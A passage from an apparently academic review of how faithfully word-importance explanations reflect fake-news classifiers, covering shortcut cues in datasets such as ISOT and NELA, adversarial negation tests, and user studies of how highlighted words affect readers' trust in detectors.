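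The theorem covers the worst case, not how often it arises in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They used the importance scores to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

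Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model until the answer is clear. This can take many queries for continuous features, about 20,000 in their example with ten features. Checking whether the verdict stays the same without one particular word takes only two queries, one with the word and one without it, and the answer is exact for the chosen way of removing the word.

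*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a group of features is correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups can succeed. For a news classifier, this is a reason to treat redundant features, such as "cnsnews", "cnsnews com" and the site's other traces, as one feature and remove them together.

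## Publisher names, topics and other shortcuts in the data

Bastings and colleagues had to plant shortcuts to know what their models relied on. Fake-news datasets already contain shortcuts, and researchers have looked for them in several audits. No audit can list them all, but the results give a fair idea of which words a faithful score should highlight.

### How labels leak into the text

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, mostly with logistic regression on TF-IDF unigrams and bigrams. The two classes differ in ways that have nothing to do with truth:

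| Property | Real articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "(Reuters)" | 99.21% | 0.04% |
| Subject labels | politicsNews, worldnews | six other labels |
| Duplicate texts | 225 | 6,026 |
| Texts under 50 characters | 1 | 835 |
| Average length in words | 396 | 437 |

The agency's name usually appears in brackets after the city at the start of an article. The subject labels are not part of the text, but they reveal whether an article is real or fake if a developer includes them in the classifier's input. A logistic regression given only the subject label classified every article correctly. (Siwek and colleagues also list the two Reuters subjects under the fake articles, which must be a mistake, since the other six already account for all 23,481 of them.) Because of duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training data after an ordinary random split,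 so the classifier can score well on them from memory.

Removing the agency's name leaves many other traces of the source. With the name and duplicates removed, Verma's classifier still gave large "fake" weights to "featured image", "getty images", "video" and "watch", which come from image credits and web-page templates. In the logistic regression by Bašić and colleagues, "read more" and "apos" probably had the same origin. The large "real" weights went to "said", weekday names and "factbox", which are all typical of newswire copy.

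When the two classes cover different subjects, a classifier can predict the label from topics and people's names. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained a logistic regression on the headlines of FakeNewsNet, a collection built from fact-checking websites. "Trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" were among the five strongest words for "unreliable". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the stories fact-checkers choose, which include a lot of celebrity clickbait. Headline words alone gave about 78% accuracy, and BERT reached only 81% with the whole article.

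The period of collection can also leak the label. In FakeNewsNet, "2018" is one of the five strongest words for "reliable", while in r/Fakeddit, a set of Reddit posts, it is one of the five strongest for "unreliable". In ISOT, 2,926 fake articles fall outside the dates that the real articles cover, so any event from those weeks can only appear in a fake article. Splitting the data by time doesn't reveal this problem. Verma's classifiers lost very little when trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, but that test used only the period in which both classes occur, so the result shows only that publishers' habits change slowly.

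Article length is a cue that doesn't carry over between datasets. Fake articles are slightly longer than real ones in ISOT. For *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) collected articles from nine political publishers. Nearly all the fake articles in that corpus come from partisan sites, whose articles average roughly 400 words, against 692 for mainstream ones. A classifier that learned from ISOT to treat longer articles as fake would have the relationship backwards in this corpus. Punctuation is harder to assess because many pipelines delete it. In Verma's audit, the input to DistilBERT included punctuation but the input to logistic regression did not, and Verma concedes that this gave DistilBERT an advantage of unknown size.

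### Testing on new publishers

To find out how much these traces matter, Zhou and colleagues used the 2018 edition of NELA, which takes its labels from publishers. They first split the articles at random, as most papers do, and then split them so that no publisher appeared in both training and evaluation data. In a third experiment, they returned to the random split but shuffled the labels among the publishers. A label was then an arbitrary fact about a site, and the only way to predict it was to recognise the site. Guessing gives 50% in every column:

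| Model | Input | Random split | New publishers | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | headline | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa | headline | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | headline and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa did almost as well with meaningless labels as with real ones. This shows that it can identify publishers from their articles, but not that it does so when the labels are real. However, its score fell by 16.5 points on new publishers, which strongly suggests that it relied mainly on identifying publishers. Bašić and colleagues found a similar fall for DistilBERT on the following year's edition.

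The 80.4% is an average over five splits, with a standard deviation of 12 points and runs ranging from below 60% to above 90%. Zhou and colleagues show that accuracy depends heavily on which sites are in the evaluation set. The ten sites that RoBERTa classified most accurately were much more similar to training sites with the same label than the ten it classified least accurately. So even the accuracy on new publishers may partly come from recognising a familiar kind of site, and a site unlike any in the training data would probably be harder to classify.

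### Larger models learn the shortcut better

One might hope that a better model would ignore such traces. Verma's results on ISOT suggest the opposite. The training data for this test contained Reuters articles on politics and fake articles with three of the six subject labels. The test data contained Reuters articles on world news and fake articles with the other three. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, and 1 is perfect:

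| Model | Random split | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | 0.9995 | 0.9475 |
| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |

DistilBERT was better on familiar subjects and worse on new ones with all five random seeds. Its classifications were worse than its ranking. Verma's figures imply that it classified about 77% of the Reuters world-news articles as fake. Its F1 score on held-out articles with the familiar subject labels was 0.9995, so nothing in the training run revealed the problem. Articles with different subject labels also came from different sites and were collected at different times, so the loss can't be attributed to topic alone.

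Verma also tested the ISOT classifiers on LIAR, where their rankings were barely better than chance, and calls this result decisive. It seems weaker evidence than the new-subject test, because LIAR's statements are far shorter than ISOT's articles and even classifiers trained on LIAR do poorly on it.

Detectors built on large language models look safer at first. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, used Llama 3 to rewrite the texts in 16 misinformation datasets so that a property such as positive sentiment or simple vocabulary matched the label in the training data. In the test data, they reversed the match. A detector that relies on the property will then be wrong nearly every time. These are the average accuracies:

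| Property matched to the label | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |

After training on the sentiment version, DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, also improved at ordinary sentiment classification by up to 26.7%. This is direct evidence that it had learned to classify sentiment instead of the intended task.

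Mistral and Llama 3 may have given steady results because Wan and colleagues only prompted them, without training them on the datasets, so the models had no chance to learn the datasets' shortcuts. Both also started not far above 50% accuracy, so they had little to lose. This explanation is simpler than Wan and colleagues' own, which is that large language models rely on deeper meaning. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on labelled news gives it the same chance to learn shortcuts that BERT had. GPT-2, for example, readily learned the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in its training data.

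The rewriting experiments show what a detector can learn under extreme conditions. Wan and colleagues created the same kind of reversal in natural data by selecting existing texts instead of rewriting them. DeBERTa's accuracy on Pheme, a set of Twitter rumours, fell from 89.7% to 31.0% when they reversed the link between sentiment and label. On one of two Kaggle news sets, it stayed at 100%, perhaps because that set has stronger cues than sentiment. Some of these tests seem very small, though. The Pheme percentages match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29.

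### Does the classifier read "not"?

A classifier that recognises publishers has little use for the difference between "is" and "is not". Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, tested this on BERT classifiers trained on two-class LIAR and on a Kaggle set of articles from the 2016 American election. They edited the test texts in three ways and counted how often the verdict changed:

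| Edit | Verdict should | LIAR | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove "not" after verbs such as "is" | change | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Replace a politician in a true statement with one from the other party | change | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Remove intensifiers such as "totally" | stay the same | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The Kaggle classifier labeled 98.8% of the original articles correctly and gave almost all of them the same label after the edit. If it relied on what the articles claimed, most of the labels should have changed.

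The 15.5% on LIAR is probably not a better result. That classifier was only 57.5% accurate, about one point more than it would get by calling every statement true. Many of its probabilities may be close to 50%, so almost any edit can flip some verdicts. Flores and Hao don't report how many verdicts flip when a harmless word such as "now" is added, so their results don't show whether "not" had any special effect.

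They also report that negating statements changed the probability of "fake" by an average of 0.021 on LIAR and −0.0001 on Kaggle. These averages are of little use, because negation should raise the probability for true statements and lower it for false ones. Even a perfect detector would average 0 on a balanced dataset.

#### What this implies for phrase scores

Adding "not" to a text measures the combined effect of the word and its interactions with the surrounding words. A classifier that adds 0.3 to the log-odds for every "not", whatever word follows it, would still flip some classifications. Better evidence that a classifier uses the words in combination would be that "not" moves the log-odds one way before "true" and the other way before "false".

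The Kaggle result still shows that the classifier's handling of "not" and the word next to it hardly ever decides its prediction, so a phrase score that presents "not true" as the main reason for a prediction would be suspect. The flip rate can't show that negation has no effect on the network's output, because negation may lower the log-odds a good deal without bringing them below 0.

Flores and Hao also scored the Kaggle classifier's words with gradient times input, but they give no score for "not". "Totally" and "completely" had small scores, which agrees with the finding that removing intensifiers rarely changed a verdict. The words with the most extreme scores included names that occur in only one or two articles, such as "Sanford", "Jody" and "Gore". "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" averaged close to 0. Flores and Hao suggest that common names appear in too many publications to be associated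 with one side.

That may be right, but averaging alone produces the same pattern. If a name's score varies randomly from article to article, its average over n articles varies in proportion to 1/√n. The average for a name that occurs in one article will vary ten times as much as the average for a name that occurs in 100, so rare names fill both ends of the list even if the classifier treats all names alike. Strong positive and negative scores for "Trump" can also cancel out. The average absolute score, compared among names of similar frequency, would be more informative.

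### When tidy highlights are a warning

A faithful explanation of a classifier trained on data like these should often look strange. On ISOT, it should highlight "Reuters", "said", "Tuesday" and "getty images". If it highlights "outrageous", "corrupt" and "shocking" instead, the method may have picked words that look suspicious to a reader and missed the ones the classifier used.

Highlighting words also can't show when a classifier relies on a word's absence. Of the ISOT articles that don't contain "(Reuters)", 99.3% are fake, so a classifier can label articles fake by default unless it finds signs of the agency. A scoring method will still rank the words that are present, and some of them will look like evidence that the article is fake. A tester can check for this default by adding a Reuters dateline to fake articles and counting how many verdicts change.

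A sound method can still produce emotive highlights. Wan and colleagues' detectors learned sentiment, so a faithful score for them should highlight emotional words. Those highlights would be tidy and correct, but the classifier would still be using a shortcut. Siwek and colleagues note more generally that explanations often reflect correlations in the training data, not causes.

#### The case for style

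Some researchers would object to calling style a shortcut at all. Potthast and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection, because BuzzFeed journalists had checked the articles claim by claim, and the tests on partisan and fake news used publishers absent from the training data. Their classifier used features such as function words, parts of speech, readability scores and the share of quoted words. They dropped any feature found in fewer than 10% of the articles, which removes most publisher-specific phrases. The satire test used another group's articles and didn't separate publishers, so publishers' habits may have helped the classifier there.

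| Task | Accuracy of style | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan or mainstream news | 75% | 51% |
| Satire or real news | 82% | 50% |
| Fake or real, within partisan news | 55% | 61% |

So style does give information about partisanship, and probably about satire. Partisan style also carries over from one political side to the other, since a classifier trained without left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as partisan. Among articles in the corpus with factual content, 39% of the partisan ones were fake, compared with 1% of the mainstream ones. A classifier that detects partisan style can therefore help fact-checkers decide what to read first, as Potthast and colleagues propose.

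Writing style can't show which partisan articles are false. On that task, a style-based classifier did worse than calling everything real. Later work has mostly kept this distinction between detecting partisanship and detecting falsehood. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019) concludes that content features work for bias and satire but often fall short for fake news. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (2024) finds stylistic features promising but says the results "remain lacklustre", possibly because models confuse differences in genre with differences in credibility. *Localization of Fake News Detection via Multitask Transfer Learning* (2019) describes a classifier in the Philippines that called a gossip article fake because gossip shares the insinuating style of fake news. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more optimistic result,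 in which their network did well on a held-out topic, but the test articles came from publishers already in the training data.

Highlights of emotive language are acceptable evidence that an article is written like partisan news, but they are misleading when shown beside the label "fake".

### Using scores to clean the data

Word scores are useful for finding shortcuts even when they are not perfectly reliable, because a developer can check each suspected shortcut. Zhou and colleagues recommend inspecting the strongest words of a simple linear model whenever someone builds a dataset. They also compare that model's accuracy with a state-of-the-art model's, because odd words and a small accuracy gap together suggest a biased dataset. On r/Fakeddit, their bag-of-words model reached 86.9% accuracy, slightly higher than the published BERT result.

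Suppose the scores suggest that a classifier relies on "getty images". Deleting the phrase from test articles and running the same classifier again shows whether its verdicts depend on the phrase. It doesn't show that the phrase is why the classifier fails on new publishers, or that removing it would help. To find that out, a developer has to:

1. delete the phrase from the training and test articles of both classes;
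2. train the classifier again, with several random seeds;
3. compare the old and the new classifier on publishers that neither has seen;
4. score the new classifier's words to see what has taken the phrase's place.

If accuracy on new publishers rises, the diagnosis was probably right, provided both classifiers were tested on the same publisher splits. Zhou and colleagues' results varied by 12 points between splits, so a three-point gain on a different split would not show that the classifier had improved.

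Accuracy on the original dataset is the wrong measure of how much a classifier relied on a publisher's name. Deleting "Reuters" from ISOT lowered the F1 score of Verma's logistic regression by only 0.49 points, from 99.35. This small loss is compatible with heavy reliance on "Reuters" before the cleaning, because a retrained classifier can switch to "said" and the weekdays.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fake News Detection*, Reis, Correia and colleagues trained about 300,000 classifiers on random sets of up to 20 features, drawn from 172 that included punctuation counts, readability and the location of a site's server. Only 2.2% of the classifiers had a probability over 0.85 of ranking a random fake story above a random true one, and even these fell into groups that separated fake from real in very different ways. A classifier retrained after a shortcut is removed from the data may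 therefore rely on another shortcut, and the old importance scores no longer apply to it.

The classes in ISOT differ in their whole manner of writing, so deleting individual words can't remove the difference. Verma removed the 1,000 unigrams with the largest weights from the vocabulary, along with every bigram that contained them, and logistic regression still reached an F1 score of 92.6.

Wan and colleagues try to remove such shortcuts by having a language model rewrite every text before training and use. In the test with simple and complex words, paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4%. In the sentiment test, accuracy was only 14.7% with paraphrasing and 40.0% with summarising, both worse than guessing. Rewriting also creates a new problem for explanations, because the classifier's word scores then refer to the rewritten text rather than the original article.

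Verma proposes changing the data instead, by collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, such as an outlet's retracted stories and the ones it stands by. The publisher's name would then not help predict whether an article is true, so a classifier would have to use other features.

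## What readers take from highlighted words

Most readers can't run deletion tests, so they have to use the highlights to decide how much to trust the classifier. Researchers study this by comparing highlights with words people marked, collecting ratings, and testing whether readers can predict the classifier's labels.

### Measuring plausibility

To measure overlap, researchers ask people to mark the words that justify a label and compare these with the words a method scores highest. A common measure is

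F1 = 2 × shared words / (highlighted words + marked words)

If a method highlights five words, a person marks four, and three are in both sets, the F1 score for their overlap is 6/9, or 0.67. Overlap scores, like deletion results, need to be compared with those for random highlights. On the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, random scores matched people's highlights almost as well as LIME's scores did.

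The formula doesn't include the classifier, so overlap can't measure faithfulness. Suppose a person marks "shocking" and "corrupt" in "shocking memo exposes corrupt senator getty images". One classifier uses only those two words, and another uses only the image credit:

| Highlighted words | Overlap (F1) | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| shocking, corrupt | 1 | faithful | unfaithful |
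| getty, images | 0 | unfaithful | faithful |

A highlight can have perfect overlap without showing what the classifier uses. A faithful highlight can also have no overlap at all, which is likely when the classifier has learned traces of the publishers.

Ratings are easier to collect, but it is hard to tell what they measure. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two explanations of a fake-review detector. One highlighted words, and the other was a short text that a language model wrote around the cues people say they use to judge reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the text averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. But ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and those of trust and decision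 support at 0.96, so participants seem to have given one overall opinion several times. They clearly preferred the text, but the ratings don't show whether it helped them judge the reviews better, or whether either explanation was faithful.

Asking readers to predict the classifier's verdict comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the right answer is whatever the classifier decided. Readers can still do well without understanding the classifier. If it calls 80% of articles fake, a reader who always guesses "fake" will be right 80% of the time. If the highlights use red for "fake", readers can infer the verdict from the colour.

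### An experiment on sharing news

In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how explanations affected people's judgement of news, their predictions of the AI's verdicts and their trust in the AI. They recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, divided them equally among five versions of a news page, and kept the data from 201.

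Everyone saw the same queue of headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes, half of them true, each with a list of related articles. The task was to share 12 true stories. Participants could also report a story as fake or skip it. The five versions offered:

- no AI;
- the AI's verdict and confidence;
- the verdict, with a heatmap of words based on attention weights;
- the verdict, with importance scores for the related articles and their sources, and the three most important sentences of each article;
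- the verdict, with both kinds of explanation.

The AI averaged four classifiers. Mohseni and colleagues arranged the queue so that the AI was right three times and then wrong once, for an accuracy of 75%.

#### Judging the news and predicting the AI

Without AI, 68.4% of the stories that participants shared were true. With the verdict and both kinds of explanation, the figure was 75.1%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.050). But this group did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the verdict, so the gain may have come from the verdict alone. The comparison didn't include the group that saw only the heatmap.

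For the last four stories, participants guessed the AI's verdict before seeing it. They were right 62.2% of the time with both kinds of explanation and 54.7% with the heatmap. None of the groups with explanations differed significantly from the group with only the verdict. Participants could have done about as well by giving their own opinion of each story. Someone who is right about 68.4% of stories will agree with an AI that is right about 75% in

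0.684 × 0.75 + 0.316 × 0.25 = 0.59

or 59% of cases, if their mistakes are independent. So there is little sign that the explanations taught people to anticipate verdicts. They did learn what kind of evidence the AI used. When asked how it reasoned, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the verdict.

#### Trust

| Explanation | Estimated accuracy of the AI | Agreement with the AI |
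|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.1% | about 0.70 |
| Word heatmap | 45.6% | 0.51 |
| Articles and sources | 58.7% | about 0.70 |
| Both kinds | 50.4% | about 0.70 |

The heatmap group agreed with the AI significantly less than every other group. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people avoid overtrusting a detector whose reasoning made little sense to them.

Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy don't support that reading well. The AI was right 75% of the time. Every group underestimated it, and the heatmap group underestimated it most. Participants therefore trusted the AI too little on this queue, and the heatmap, if it had any effect, lowered their trust further. Lower trust might still be appropriate for later use, because a detector that relies on keywords could be less accurate on other news.

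The agreement rate also depends on how often participants opened the AI's verdicts. It counts only stories for which the participant opened the verdict and agreed with it, but divides by all the stories they shared or reported. A participant who opened 70% of the verdicts and agreed with 73% of those would score 0.51. The heatmap group opened verdicts less often than the group with both kinds of explanation, so some of its low agreement may reflect a lack of interest rather than disagreement.

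Testing for overtrust requires looking separately at the stories the AI got wrong, and Mohseni and colleagues don't report those results. Overall accuracy can't replace them because it can rise even when readers accept more of the AI's mistakes. Suppose readers accept 70% of an AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, and an explanation raises this to 80%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the readers' overall accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but their accuracy on the stories it gets wrong falls from 30% to 20%.

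### When the top words make no sense

Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Evaluating Fake News Detection Models from Explainable Machine Learning Perspectives*, examined three detectors trained on PolitiFact stories from FakeNewsNet. They used integrated gradients to find the words that contributed most across the dataset:

| Detector | Accuracy | Top words in the articles |
|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 82% | content, old, gallup, it's, remembered, end, I'm |
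| HDSF | 74% | of, 2016, ohio, "incrdiabily", thank, training, lowering |
| TCNN-URG | 80% | none available |

The third detector converts text into a form that can't be turned back into words, so it has no comparable word list. dEFEND also takes users' comments as input, and its top words in those were "trump" and "fakenews".

Alharbi and colleagues consider words such as "of" and "it's" meaningless and say that these words reduce people's confidence in the detectors. They report from an experiment with readers that explanations may weaken public trust in a detector, regardless of its accuracy.

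If the scores are faithful, this loss of trust is useful. "2016" could easily reflect when someone collected the articles, as "2018" probably did in the headline classifier for the same collection. But readers would also lose trust if the scores were wrong and the detector was sound. Alharbi and colleagues treat odd words as a fault of the detector, so they assume that integrated gradients correctly identified the words it relied on.

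### When the explanation makes sense

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested explanations that people were likely to find sensible. They showed eight news items to 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, who rated each item's truthfulness before and after seeing a rating attributed to an AI. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlights and a readability score, and a third saw a written justification. The study used no real AI. The researchers marked the highlights by hand, using yellow for passages that bore on the item's truthfulness and cyan for emotional language. People also wrote the justifications.

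The simulated AI was right about six of the eight items. Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% on their own to 82% with its help, while journalists' rose from 88% to 89%. The crowdworkers can't simply have copied the AI, because that would have given them 75%. However, Schmitt and colleagues deliberately put the two wrong ratings on items that were clearly true or clearly fake, so the mistakes were easier to catch than they might be in practice.

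Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations improved the crowdworkers' performance. Their main evidence is that journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both saw highlights (p = 0.02) but not when both saw written explanations (p = 0.32). With only 9 and 10 journalists in these groups, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence. The difference was also not significant when both saw only the rating (p = 0.06).

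Crowdworkers who saw highlights reported significantly more trust in the AI than those who saw only the rating, and so did those who saw written explanations. (The paper's discussion section contradicts this result, saying that only the written explanations had a significant effect.) There was no model behind the highlights, so they could not be faithful. People can evidently gain trust in a classifier from highlights that contain no information about it.

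Journalists and crowdworkers both followed the AI less often when it was wrong, so their trust wasn't entirely blind. Journalists followed its wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. Schmitt and colleagues say that written explanations in particular led to overreliance, but in their results section they compare journalists with crowdworkers and different kinds of news item, not different explanations.

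#### Explanations that conflict

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations of a claim's wording with written explanations of its social context, such as who had shared it. Explanations based on wording alone can mislead. In the paper's example, an explanation might flag a sentence saying that the COVID-19 pandemic has "deeply shaken our world" as manipulative because of its emotional language, although the sentence is reasonable.

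In an experiment on COVID-19 claims, people detected misinformation better when two explanations agreed than when they saw only one. When the two conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. A second experiment, which added political claims, confirmed the benefit of agreement. Some participants responded to a conflict by looking for more evidence, while others kept their existing belief. Readers can't notice such a conflict when a highlight shows only wording.

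### Warning or false authority

The findings of these studies are consistent if readers mostly respond to whether an explanation makes sense, so that odd keywords lower their trust and sensible passages raise it. Highlights can then help readers recognize a bad model, but only if they are faithful enough to show the odd words or phrases it uses.

The evidence that highlights can make people trust a verdict more than they should is somewhat more direct. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, trust rose even though no model had produced the highlights. *HoT* (2025) reports similar evidence from arithmetic and reading questions, where highlights linked language models' answers to facts in the question. With the highlights, people checked an answer about 15 seconds faster but were also more inclined to believe it was correct. They judged 84% of the correct answers correctly and only 55% of the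 wrong ones.

Lower trust isn't enough to show that highlights work as a warning, though the case for them rests largely on it. A useful warning should reduce agreement with wrong verdicts more than with right ones. Researchers could test this by showing readers both faithful and merely plausible highlights for a sound classifier and for one known to rely on a shortcut.

Another option is to show readers the highlights without the classifier's verdict. They then have no verdict to defer to, although the highlights still direct their attention. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes an experiment in which explanations alone slightly improved people's ability to detect deception.

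### Effects of colour and layout

Two displays of the same scores can leave different impressions. Singh (2023), in *How do different explanation presentation strategies of feature and data attribution techniques*, a bachelor's thesis, showed 20 students explanations of fact-checking verdicts and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. LIME scores appeared as a heatmap over the text and as word clouds, in which larger words had more influence:

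| Display of LIME scores | Attractive | Easy to understand | Informative | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 1.90 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.45 |
| Word clouds | 3.45 | 2.35 | 2.05 | 1.75 |

The students found the word clouds more attractive but less convincing, because they showed words without their context. One compared the heatmap to a Christmas tree. The sample is small and Singh didn't vary the order of the displays, so the exact differences mean little.

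Singh suggests leaving a word uncoloured if its score is less than a quarter of the largest. Mohseni and colleagues also removed very small scores from their heatmap. Leaving out low scores makes a highlight easier to read, but it can hide most of the evidence. If one word scores 4 and forty others score 0.9 each, the forty add up to 36, yet the reader sees only one coloured word and will think the verdict depended on it.

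Colour scales cause a similar problem when software adjusts them to each article. The top word is then always dark red, whether it adds 3 to the log-odds or 0.03, so readers can't tell a decisive word from the largest of many negligible ones. Even on a fixed scale, as Naveed and colleagues point out, shading shows only "less" or "more", and readers have to work out for themselves why a word matters.

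SHAP's software often gives a span of words one joint score, and shading the whole span in one colour hides how much each word contributed. If one word accounts for the entire score, readers may mistake the words around it for evidence. Shading whole spans can also make a highlight seem more plausible, since a full sentence is easier to interpret than an isolated "of".

The shade of a highlighted sentence may not represent its influence on the verdict. *Tell Me Why It's Fake* (Purificato, Shahania and De Luca, 2022) describes an interface that colours sentences by their similarity to sentences from known fake or real sources. In its example, the detector calls a BBC article about the war in Ukraine fake with 78% confidence. Purificato and colleagues stress that the example illustrates the interface, not the detector's accuracy. The interface colours "what is happening in Ukraine is terrible"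 dark red, for strongly fake, because a disinformation site had published nearly the same words. The source appears only when the reader moves the cursor over the sentence, so at first glance the colour looks like evidence that the sentence is false.
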